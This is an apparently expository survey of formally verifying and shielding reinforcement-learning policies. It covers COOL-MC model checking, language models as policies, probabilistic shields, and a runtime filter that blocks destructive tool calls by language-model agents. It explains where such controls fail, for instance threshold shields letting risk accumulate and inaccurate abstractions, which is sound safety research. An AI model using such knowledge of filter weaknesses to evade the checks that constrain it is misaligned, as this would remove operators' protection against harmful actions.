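Akshay and colleagues ran this comparison on seven small models. RiverSwim, a standard chain of states in which the agent moves against a current, passes with a B of 15.7, an η of 0.01 and a guaranteed fall of 0.843. A cyclic model whose forward transitions have probability 0.01 fails. Its expected number of steps reaches 200, so even an η of 0.0167 brings the guaranteed fall to −2.333. For a model with 100 states and one rare transition, the guaranteed fall is −105.667.

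The certificate was valid in all seven cases, including the three that failed the test. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is pessimistic because it multiplies the total error by the largest value of V, even if the errors and the large values are in different places.

This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers knew the true models and could compute the actual fall. An operator with only an estimated model cannot, and has no guarantee when the condition fails. Estimating the model accurately enough to meet the condition can also take an enormous amount of data. If the smallest probability is 0.1 and the target is up to ten steps away, the general bound on B is about 10¹⁴, and the permitted error shrinks accordingly. Akshay and colleagues do not know whether this exponential dependence on distance can be avoided. They also leave reach-avoid certificates to future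 work, although the step with Bη should carry over to finite models, because only condition 4 involves the transition probabilities.

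## How can a trained policy be checked exactly by asking it for actions?

If an environment has finitely many states, a checker can run the policy on each state that can arise to see which action it chooses, without examining the network's weights. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool of the same name that works this way. The user supplies an MDP, a trained policy and a requirement, and the tool computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement in that MDP.

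### Building the chain

COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain one state at a time:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give that state to the policy and record the action it returns.
3. Look up the action in the MDP and add every next state that has a positive probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each state not yet seen, until no new state appears.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm, a program that computes probabilities in Markov models.

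One query per state is enough if the policy is memoryless and deterministic, because such a policy always returns the same action in the same state. The tool also stops expanding a state once the outcome being checked is decided there, for instance after a fall.

The chain leaves out actions that the policy never takes, so it can be much smaller than the MDP. In a taxi task, the MDP has 8,576 states, and the trained network reaches 252 of them. The reduction is smaller in a task where an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The MDP for that task has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it. The chain still has a million states but only 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the chain was too large for the laptop.

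### The equations that Storm solves

Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. For every other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the chain's probability of moving from s to s′. This gives one linear equation per state.

For the robot that tosses a fair coin between the ledge and the detour, there is only one equation to solve:

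x(start) = 0.7 · x(goal) + 0.245 · x(start) + 0.055 · x(fall).

With x(goal) = 0 and x(fall) = 1, this becomes 0.755 · x(start) = 0.055, so x(start) = 11/151, or 7.3%. Adding up the probabilities of the infinitely many paths to a fall gave the same answer.

The rule about states with no path to danger is necessary because the equation for a robot that stands still forever would otherwise be x = x, which every number solves.

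*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to solve such systems, including one that works in exact fractions and would return 11/151. The usual numerical methods are faster but leave a small error, so "exact" here means calculated from the whole chain instead of a sample of runs.

### Writing down the requirement

Users state requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, a formal language for the probabilities of events over time. Two requirements for the robot could be:

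- P≤0.05 (◇ fall). The probability of eventually falling is at most 5%. The symbol ◇ means "eventually".
- P≥0.9 (¬fall U goal). With probability at least 90%, the robot does not fall until it reaches the goal. The symbol ¬ means "not", and U means "until".

The coin-tossing robot violates the first requirement, since it falls 7.3% of the time. It meets the second, because it reaches the goal with probability 0.7/0.755, or 92.7%. A robot that never moves meets the first requirement because it never falls, but fails the second because it never reaches the goal. Storm can also return the probability itself instead of a yes or no. Adding a step limit to ◇ restricts the check to, say, the first 20 moves.

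### Four kinds of policy on one frozen lake

Step 2 needs only an action, so the same procedure works for anything that returns one. Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, allows a comparison. An agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite corner without falling into one of its four holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side.

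Gross and colleagues trained a deep network on this task. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb prompted language models to play it. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Gross trained a quantum circuit for it. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (November 2026), Gross had language models write the weights of a small network without any training.

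| What computes the policy | What the tool gets from it | Result on Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by deep reinforcement learning | One action | Falls in with probability 0.18 |
| Five prompted language models | A word, which a parser turns into an action | Four fall in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, one with probability 0 |
| Trained quantum circuit | A probability for each action | Reaches the goal with probability 0.03 |
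| Network with weights written by a language model | One action | Reaches the goal with probability 0.822 |

Storm calculates that the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.822. If a policy's runs always end either at the goal or in the water, they must therefore end in the water at least 17.8% of the time, so the trained network is close to the best possible.

An ordinary network trained in the same way reached the goal with probability only 0.04, so the quantum circuit's low score has little to do with quantum computing. Measuring a quantum circuit gives a random outcome, and the circuit's design determines the probabilities. Gross calculated those probabilities on an ordinary computer and used them to weight the transitions. This took 84 seconds for a road-crossing game, compared with 4 seconds for the ordinary network.

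The calculation can also include hardware noise. Most kinds of noise made the circuits worse, but in a small skiing task, a low level of amplitude damping (a loss of energy) raised the success probability to 27% above the ordinary network's. The noise on a real quantum computer is not fully known, so the result there would be approximate.

### Weights written by a language model

The two language models in the November 2026 study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, received the MDP's code, the requirement and the network's shape, then wrote every weight as a number. This is feasible with ReLU networks because two units can test a threshold. For whole numbers x and c, max(0, x − c + 1) − max(0, x − c) equals 1 when x is at least c and 0 otherwise. A language model can combine such tests into rules like "if fuel is low, drive to the gas station".

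Gross ran both models three times on each of three tasks: Frozen Lake, a taxi that must complete two jobs, and a simplified stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network the model wrote reached the best possible probability. When Gross then checked the six taxi networks on three jobs instead of two, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed these two failures, because the two-job chain has no state in which two jobs are done and a third is waiting.

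A harder requirement was that the taxi complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Gross's procedure gave the language model a list of the network's mistakes, and the model's corrections raised this accuracy to 98.4%. But the corrected network met the requirement with probability 0. Accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never visits, and one wrong action can make every run fail if every run passes through the state where it occurs. After the language model received Storm's result, it repaired the network in one attempt.

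### Larger tasks for trained networks

The exact figure for one policy is most useful when compared with the range for all policies. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, computed both for a 717-state model of intensive care built from the records of about 17,000 patients. The probability of survival ranges from 63.3% to 87.5% across all possible treatment policies. The trained network reached the maximum, which is less impressive because it learned by imitating an optimal policy that Storm had already computed. Its chain also contained all 717 states, so building it reduced the number of transitions but not the number of states.

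The saving was larger in a task of maintaining three bridges over 20 years. In *COOL-MC*, a case study named after the tool, Gross (2026) trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons to divide a limited budget between the bridges. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions. The chain for checking whether any bridge ever fails has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and took 51 seconds to build and check. Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55%, while under the best possible policy it is 0.

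Queries can also test what a policy would do if it had false information. Gross changed the year in the network's input so that it always indicated the last four years of the plan, but left the bridges unchanged. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the network had learned to neglect maintenance near the end, when a later collapse would no longer reduce its reward.

### Language models as policies

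Gross and colleagues used a language model as a policy. A program turns each state into a prompt containing a description of the task, the current values and a request for the name of an action. A parser extracts the action from the reply, or uses a default action if it finds none. With the random seed fixed, the same prompt always gives the same reply, so the whole system is a deterministic, memoryless policy.

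They tested five small open models on three tasks. On Frozen Lake, the prompt listed the positions of the holes and explained how the ice works. In the taxi task, the model had to reach a gas station before running out of fuel. In the stock market task, it could buy, sell or hold, and had to avoid losing all its money and stocks. Each cell below gives the failure probability, the number of reachable states, and the time taken to build and check the chain.

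| Policy | Falls into the water | Taxi runs out of fuel | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98; 17 states; 15,276 s | 0; 6 states; 34 s | No result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97; 17 states; 13 s | 1; 11 states; 13 s | 0.15; 691 states; 678 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96; 17 states; 3 s | 1; 11 states; 7 s | 0; 48 states; 10 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96; 17 states; 14 s | 0; 11 states; 21 s | 0; 94 states; 133 s |
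| Mistral 7B | 0; 4 states; 0.5 s | 1; 11 states; 5 s | 0; 48 states; 8 s |
| Trained network | 0.18; 14 states; under 1 s | 0; 252 states; 5 s | 0; 130 states; under 1 s |

Mistral's policy never reaches the goal on Frozen Lake, although its 0 looks like the best result in the table. It had only four reachable states, and any chain that includes the goal has at least seven, because the goal is six moves from the start. Under the rules of the grid, the only policy that reaches exactly four cells and no hole is one that answers "up" everywhere in the top row. The agent pushes against the edge of the grid and slips left and right forever, so it never falls. A requirement of the form "no fall until the goal" would have given this policy a probability of 0.

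Other results of zero also need careful interpretation. DeepSeek's taxi never ran out of fuel, but two of the model's replies, in a chain of only six states, contained no valid action. The default action replaced them, so the result covers the model, prompt, parser and default together. Avoiding bankruptcy also doesn't show that a trader made money.

These results are weak evidence about what larger language models can do. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try to find the best prompts, because they wanted to show that such a check is possible. The models that wrote optimal networks a year later were much more capable, although they were given a different task and the full code of the environment.

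### Policies that choose at random

Language models normally sample their replies, and many reinforcement learning methods also produce policies that choose actions at random. The original COOL-MC checked such a policy as if it always took its most probable action, which can give a badly wrong answer. For example, if the robot takes the ledge with probability 0.4 and the detour otherwise, this method gives the failure probability for always taking the detour, 2.0%, when the true figure is 6.5%.

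Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, solved this by following every action to which the policy gives a positive probability and weighting each transition by the probability of the action that leads to it. This gives the induced chain exactly. In a version of the game Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, always taking the most probable action never led to a collision. The full policy collided with probability 1, because even a small chance of a bad move can add up to certainty over unlimited time.

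The exact method takes longer because more states become reachable. For Crazy Climber, the number of states rose from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the time rose from 1.5 to 1,325 seconds, and both methods gave a collision probability of 0.84.

Sometimes we can tell which actions a policy might take but not how probable each one is. For example, a fuel gauge might not distinguish between 8, 9 and 10 units. COOL-MC can keep every action that the network would choose at any of those levels and compute the highest and lowest failure probabilities. This range may be narrower than the one for the whole MDP.

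For language models, the exact method needs the probability of each action. The software that Gross and colleagues used in their study of language-model policies did not provide the probabilities of tokens (words or parts of words). Even with those probabilities, the checker would have to add up the probabilities of all the replies that mean the same action, and there may be many, especially if the model writes out its reasoning first.

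*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) shows how quickly the number of states grows. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, builds a chain whose states are pieces of text. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens, stopping at a chosen share of the total probability or a maximum number of tokens, and sends everything else to a single end state. With at most 15 tokens kept per step, checking the five tokens Mistral 7B generates after "The player won because" took 255,085 states and about 13 hours. The probability of text leaning towards male terms was 3.65%.

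That figure is exact for the shortened chain but only a lower bound for the model itself, whose true figure could be much higher. The tool's target was to keep 80% of the probability at each step, which leaves about 33% after five steps (0.8⁵). Up to about two thirds of the probability could therefore be in the end state, or more where the limit of 15 tokens applied.

### What the method needs

Someone first has to write the MDP, with a finite number of states and actions, and the result applies to the real system only as far as the MDP describes it accurately. The bridge study used invented rates of deterioration, so its 3.55% does not describe any real bridge. The sepsis model is based on patient records from 2001 to 2012, and treatment has changed since then.

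The number of states also multiplies with each new variable. A fourth bridge with ten possible conditions could make the bridge model up to ten times as large. Building the chain usually takes longer than checking it with Storm. For the 10 × 10 obstacle grid, building took 3,106 seconds and checking took 226 seconds.

Building the chain takes so long partly because every state needs a query. These queries add little time for a small network but a lot for a language model. DeepSeek-R1 needed about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Even a model that answers in one second would need nearly 12 days for a chain of a million states.

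Fixing the seed makes a language model's replies repeatable, but the result then holds only for that seed. With another seed, the same model may take different actions and have a different failure probability. Gross notes in the November 2026 study that models run through a cloud service may not be repeatable even when they always select the most probable token. The written networks avoid this problem because their weights don't change after the language model has finished.

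Last, the policy must be memoryless. Gross suggests the usual remedy of adding the relevant history to the state, but the number of states grows quickly with the length of that history. A policy that remembers the last two of 16 cells has at most 256 combinations to check, while one that remembers the last five has up to about a million. A language-model agent that rereads its full transcript has ten billion possible transcripts in a task with ten tool calls, each with ten possible results.

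## How can a filter on actions make every policy safe?

A shield restricts which actions reach the environment, so one proof can show that every policy used with it is safe, whereas querying a policy in every state verifies only that policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, so this kind also works on a policy trained without a shield.

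### Classical shields

An action can be harmless now but leave the agent unable to guarantee safety later. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After opening or closing the valve, the controller must wait three seconds before moving it again. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but up to 6 litres can flow in before the controller can close it. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres.

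For an MDP with finitely many states, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Let W be the set of all states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove from W every state in which each action has some chance of leading outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly those actions whose possible next states all lie in W. At least one such action always exists, since otherwise step 2 would have removed the state. The calculation requires the possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

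Every policy behind this shield is safe if the run starts in W, because each permitted action keeps the run in W, and W contains no unsafe states. This holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, even if it uses memory or randomness or is still learning.

The shield also never blocks an action chosen by a policy that was already safe, meaning one with a failure probability of zero. Let p be the smallest nonzero transition probability in the MDP. In a state removed in round n, every action leads with probability at least p to an unsafe state or one removed in an earlier round, so every policy fails from that state with probability at least pⁿ. A blocked action has some chance of leading outside W, where failure has a positive probability whatever the agent does next. A policy that sometimes chooses a blocked action therefore wasn't safe.

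Both results depend on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues require an abstraction that allows for everything the real environment can do. If the tank's inlet can deliver 3 litres per second but the abstraction assumes less, the tank may overflow despite the shield. If the abstraction allows for events that never happen, the shield may block actions that are safe in reality.

The abstraction can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In the submarine game Seaquest, a deep network played from images of the screen, while the shield used only the depth, oxygen level and number of divers on board. The submarine never broke the rules about when to surface, and the shield did not change the agent's performance. The shield read these values directly from the game simulator, but a real submarine would need reliable sensors. In a driving task, a shield that took two seconds to compute prevented all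 crashes, while an unshielded network was still crashing at the end of training.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The robot at the ledge has no classical shield. It can fall whether it takes the ledge or the detour, so step 2 removes the start state.

Alternatively, a shield can permit only the actions with the lowest failure probability. For the robot, this forbids the ledge and cuts the worst case from 10% to 2.0%. In any MDP, every policy under such a shield has the lowest achievable failure probability. The same induction as before proves this, because each permitted action leaves the lowest achievable failure probability unchanged on average.

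This shield can be much stricter than the operator wants. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of failure. A robot that randomly takes the ledge 20% of the time falls with probability 4.6%, which is within the limit, but the shield still blocks it whenever it tries the ledge. In a small corridor environment, Heck and colleagues found that a shield of this kind allowed only 2% of a reward-seeking agent's choices.

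Threshold shields are a common compromise. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of failure if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits every action whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. For the robot, the ledge has a risk of 10% and the detour 2.0%, so a threshold of 5% forbids the ledge.

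However, the agent may not act as safely as possible afterwards, and the shield assesses each new risk separately. Suppose a route crosses ten ledges, each with a 5% chance of a fall and a risk-free way round. A shield with a 5% threshold permits the robot to cross all ten. A robot that does so falls with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the ledges never end, it eventually falls with probability 1.

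The formal guarantees that Pranger and Könighofer describe for their shields apply to the risk calculated for each action, but limiting each action's risk does not limit the risk of the whole run. Heck and colleagues tested a threshold shield on a power-management task where the failure probability was supposed to stay below 1%. The shield blocked nothing, and the agent's failure probability was 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

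### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would keep every policy within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects it. Classical shields do both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs for which no shield can do both.

Suppose a lift takes a robot to the east or west side of a building, with equal probability. On either side, the robot can act safely or take an action that always ends in failure. The limit on the failure probability is 50%.

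| On the east side | On the west side | Failure probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Bad | Safe | 50% | Yes |
| Safe | Bad | 50% | Yes |
| Bad | Bad | 100% | No |

A fully permissive shield must not change the actions of the first three policies. Suppose the robot is on the east side and chooses the bad action. The shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the west side, so it must allow the action in case the robot would have been safe there. For the same reason, it must allow the bad action on the west side. The shield therefore also allows a robot to take the bad action on both sides, and that robot always fails.

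The example works unchanged for any limit v of at least 50%. For a smaller v, it works if the bad action fails with probability 2v. Taking that action on one side then gives a failure probability of v, and taking it on both sides gives 2v. The argument does not work for a limit of zero, because taking the bad action on even one side exceeds the limit.

Giving the shield more memory does not help, because the theorem covers even shields that receive the whole history of the run and the agent's exact current action probabilities. These shields still have no information about how the agent would have acted in runs that did not happen, and the failure probability depends on that too.

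### Shields that enforce a limit

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of the ideal. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the branches it did not enter. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far, weighting each risk by the probability of reaching the point where the agent took it. Once the total would exceed what the limit allows, the shield permits only the safest actions. It never overrules a policy that respects the limit, but it doesn't always enforce the limit. In the lift example, it allows the bad action on both sides.

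The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the other branches and for the future. It always enforces the limit, but it blocks the bad action on both sides of the building. If a robot always tries to cross the original ledge and the limit is 5%, the shield forces two detours and then permits the ledge, for a total failure probability of 3.9%. With only one detour, the total would be 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.1, or 5.9%.

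A saturated shield falls between these. It enforces the limit and could not allow any other policy without breaking it. In the lift example, one saturated shield permits the bad action only on the east side, and another only on the west. A third permits it on either side with probability up to one half. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but they have no algorithm for computing one.

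Designers can build the filter, called a shield, by first permitting only the safest actions and then going through a log of the agent's choices. They add each choice to the permitted actions if the worst-case policy would still respect the safety limit. The order of the log matters, because the first bad action may use up all the risk that the limit allows.

An online version needs no log and updates the shield after each episode. It must not update during an episode, because it would then permit the bad action on whichever side the robot was on, and a robot that took the bad action on both sides would always fail.

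The table shows results for agents trained only for reward, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the failure probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Environment | No shield | Safest actions only | Threshold shield | Built online | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87% | 9.7%; 91% |
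| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 20.0%; 74% |

The threshold shield broke the limit in two of the four environments. In the large drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The gains from the new shields were smaller under stricter limits. With a 5% limit in the large drone task, the shield built from a log allowed 26% of choices, compared with 16% when only the safest actions were allowed.

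The new shields are fast enough for many uses. Even the slowest handled about 700 choices per second, and none needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. All of them require a known MDP. The online version learns which choices the agent tends to make, but not the environment's probabilities.

### Asking the agent to declare its risks

The impossibility theorem assumes that the shield receives only the history and the agent's current choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ask the agent for more. Each run starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With every choice, the agent also declares a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the declaration if it meets two conditions:

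- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no more than the current budget.
- Each new budget is at least the lowest failure probability achievable from that state.

An unsafe state therefore needs a budget of 1. By induction, the probability of failing within k steps never exceeds the current budget. This bound clearly holds for k = 0. If it holds for k − 1 steps, the probability of failing within k steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which is no more than the current one.

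In the lift example, a robot whose policy takes the bad action only on the east side declares a budget of 1 for the east and 0 for the west. The average is 50%, so the shield accepts. If the lift then goes west, the budget is 0 and the shield blocks the bad action. The robot has to declare both budgets before it observes which side it will reach, which gives the shield the information it lacked. Any policy within the limit can pass by declaring its true failure probabilities.

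Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on several tasks, including a Pacman game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training and earned more reward than two standard methods that try to learn the safety constraint.

However, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one on two tasks where the agent had to get past a lake of lava. The unshielded agent learned to go straight through the dangerous area, while the shielded one had to find a longer, safer route.

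### Does a shield cost performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that shields need not reduce an agent's reward in the long run, despite the common objection that they do so by interfering with learning. They call a filter perfect if it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An agent that trains and runs behind a perfect filter can earn as much reward as the best safe policy.

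To prove this, they treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent may choose any action, but the actions that get through are exactly the safe ones. So in each state, choosing the best action to send to the filter is the same as choosing the best safe action directly. The two problems have the same equation for the best achievable reward and therefore the same solution. The filtered environment is still an MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here, provided the agent still explores enough.

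The theorem assumes that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that the environment and the filter do not change over time. "Safe" means a failure probability of exactly zero. A classical shield computed from an exact model is a perfect filter in this sense, but one computed from a coarse abstraction may not be.

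The comparison is with the best safe policy, which may earn less than the best policy overall. A shield that is stricter than necessary lowers the reward further. With the reward used earlier for the robot, always crossing the ledge earns 0.80 on average. If the operator accepts a 5% failure probability, the best permitted policy mixes the two routes and earns 0.790, while a shield that forbids the ledge reduces this to 0.784. The objection therefore holds for overly strict shields, although the loss here is small.

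How training treats blocked actions also affects what the agent learns. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, agents that received a penalty for each blocked action settled on a suboptimal path. The only agent to find the best path received no penalty and gave the shield three ranked actions to choose from. In Oh and colleagues' theorem, the agent also receives no penalty, only the ordinary reward for the action that the filter lets through. An agent trained without penalties may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

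Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it drove round a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead before each action, and let the action through only if a backup policy could then bring the car to a stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. It allowed some violations, but two training methods without a filter led to more.

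The filtered agents' final rewards were at least as high as the unfiltered agents'. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results don't test the theorem directly. The theorem also doesn't predict how long learning takes, which may be why shields can speed it up on the circle task and slow it down near the lava.

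### When the probabilities are unknown

Most of these shields need the environment's transition probabilities, which operators often have to estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that probably contains the true one. Its shield still uses declared risk budgets but checks them against the worst probabilities within the intervals.

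Suppose engineers simulate the robot's detour 1,000 times and count 10 falls and 490 returns to the start. Standard 95% intervals put the probability of a fall between 0.5% and 1.8%, and the probability of a return between 46% and 52%. Both intervals hold together with at least 90% confidence. The worst-case failure probability is then 0.0183 / (1 − 0.5215), or about 3.8%, almost twice the true value of 2.0%. These data are enough to build a shield with a 5% limit, but not one with a 3% limit. After 20,000 simulations with the same proportions, the worst case would fall to about 2.3%.

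As with certificates computed on a learned model, rare transitions may be missing from the data, so engineers must either know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with an overall confidence level of 95%. With few samples, the robust shields were cautious and the agents earned less reward, and in one version of Pacman there was too little data to build a shield. With more samples, rewards came close to those achieved with a known model.

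Shields built from plain estimates often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety limit when data were scarce. The robust shields met the limit in the tests, but each test used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small failure probability, so the theorem is much better evidence of their safety.

At the stated confidence level, a robust shield keeps the agent within the limit during and after training. But the data must first be collected by trying every action in every state of the safety model, including the dangerous ones. That is acceptable in an accurate simulator, but much less so with a physical robot on a ledge.

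Other methods learn about the environment while the agent acts. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a backup policy for safety alongside the task policy. The shield allows the task policy's action only if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup policy is below a limit for that step. These limits must add up to no more than the total limit, which prevents risks from accumulating as they do behind a threshold shield. If a total limit of 5% is spread evenly over the ten ledges, each crossing may have a risk of at most 0.5%, so the shield blocks them all. This is strict, because a robot that crossed only one ledge would fall 5% of the time, which is within the total limit.

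Their guarantee depends on what the operator knows at the start:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the agent is safe from the start of training.
- If the agent estimates the probabilities as it acts, the guarantee is statistical, and the shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead.
- If the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee is only that its estimates converge. It may fail many times before they do.

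*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also does without a model, but it gives a guarantee that holds during training. Its shield relies on a critic, a network that estimates the future cost of each action. The paper proves an upper bound on the agent's expected cost throughout training, and this bound depends on the critic's accuracy. Because the bound is on expected cost, it limits the failure probability only if the designer defines the cost accordingly. The bound is also weak when the critic is inaccurate, and the critic may be very inaccurate early in training, before the agent has seen many failures.

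## Can such a filter cover an agent built on a language model?

Most of the shields described so far work on a finite list of states. A language-model agent chooses each action after reading its whole transcript, which can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei therefore compute the filter on a small set of states but let the agent use the full transcript. Their method also works when the environment's probabilities are unknown, because it estimates them from ordinary logs of an agent at work.

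### From transcripts to states

Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no questions about the transcript, and the answers together form the state. The simulated file system that Baheri and Wei built uses four questions: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. There are therefore at most 16 possible states, however long the transcript gets.

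The actions are types of tool call, such as reading or deleting a file. If deleting is more dangerous in one directory than in another, either the action or the state has to record the directory. One action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a human.

For each state, the filter lists the permitted actions, which always include HALT. It never executes a forbidden call. If the agent made a forbidden call in the tests with language models, the system asked it to choose again, and halted after the fourth forbidden call in a row. The theorem treats the agent and this retry rule as one policy.

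The theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The current facts and the chosen action are enough to predict the next facts. The rest of the transcript adds nothing.
2. Harm is permanent, so a run that becomes unsafe stays unsafe.
3. The agent can always stop, and stopping is safe.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent chose it.

The second assumption is fairly easy to meet, since a fact can record that harm has occurred. The third is plausible for a file system but can fail elsewhere. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

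The fourth can fail if the action types are too broad. Suppose a tool runs any code the agent writes, and the log records only "run code". The chance of harm then depends on the code, and therefore on the agent. The engineers would have to divide these calls into classes whose members behave alike, which is hard for such a general tool.

### A confidence set from logs

For each state and action, the engineers list every next state that could follow. They need not know the probabilities, but leaving out a possible next state invalidates the guarantee. Let m be the number of states on the list, n the number of logged outcomes used, and R the number of state-action pairs. If the guarantee may be wrong with probability at most δ, the allowed error is

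β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) ).

The confidence set C(s, a) contains every probability distribution over the listed next states whose total absolute difference from the logged frequencies is at most β. If only one next state is possible, its probability is 1 and doesn't need to be estimated. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the sets simultaneously contain their true distributions.

The formula assumes a fixed n, but in real logs n may depend on the outcomes. For example, an agent might keep using a tool until the tool first fails and then avoid it. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each pair before looking at any data and use exactly the first n outcomes, which determines whether an outcome counts before it occurs. If a pair has fewer than n outcomes, its set contains every distribution over the listed next states.

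### One bound for every agent

Let U(k, s) be the bound on the probability of harm within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if the agent has halted. With no steps left, it is 0 in every other safe state. Otherwise,

U(k, s) = the maximum over permitted actions a, and over distributions q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) · U(k − 1, s′).

This is the earlier recursion for the highest failure probability, with a second maximum over every distribution q that is consistent with the logs. It is easy to find the worst q by starting from the logged frequencies and moving up to β/2 of the probability from the least risky next states to the riskiest.

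In the robot example, suppose the filter permits only the detour and HALT. Suppose also that the logs contain 1,000 attempts at each route, the logged frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities, and δ is 5%. For the detour, m = 3 and R = 2, so β is about 0.105. The worst distribution shifts 5.2 percentage points of probability from the goal to the fall, which raises the chance of falling on each attempt from 1% to 6.2%. Over ten attempts, the bound on the chance of falling is 12.2%, while the true chance is 2.0%. With 100,000 logged attempts, the bound would be 3.0%.

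The separate intervals in the previous section gave 3.8% from 1,000 attempts, though at a slightly lower confidence level. They were tighter because an interval for a rare event is narrow, whereas β allows as large a shift towards rare outcomes as towards common ones.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every agent that takes only actions the filter permits fails with probability at most U(k, s), for every starting state s and every k up to the task's time limit T. The proof adds one step to the earlier induction. If U is an upper bound on the failure probability for k − 1 steps, then the true expected value after any permitted action is at most the maximum over C(s, a), because the true distribution is in that set. U is therefore an upper bound for k steps too.

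This calculation doesn't involve the agent, so an operator can replace the language model without recomputing the bound, as long as the tools, their permissions, the chosen facts and the definition of harm stay the same. The operator can also use the same logs to design the filter and to certify it, because the choice of filter doesn't affect whether the confidence sets are all correct.

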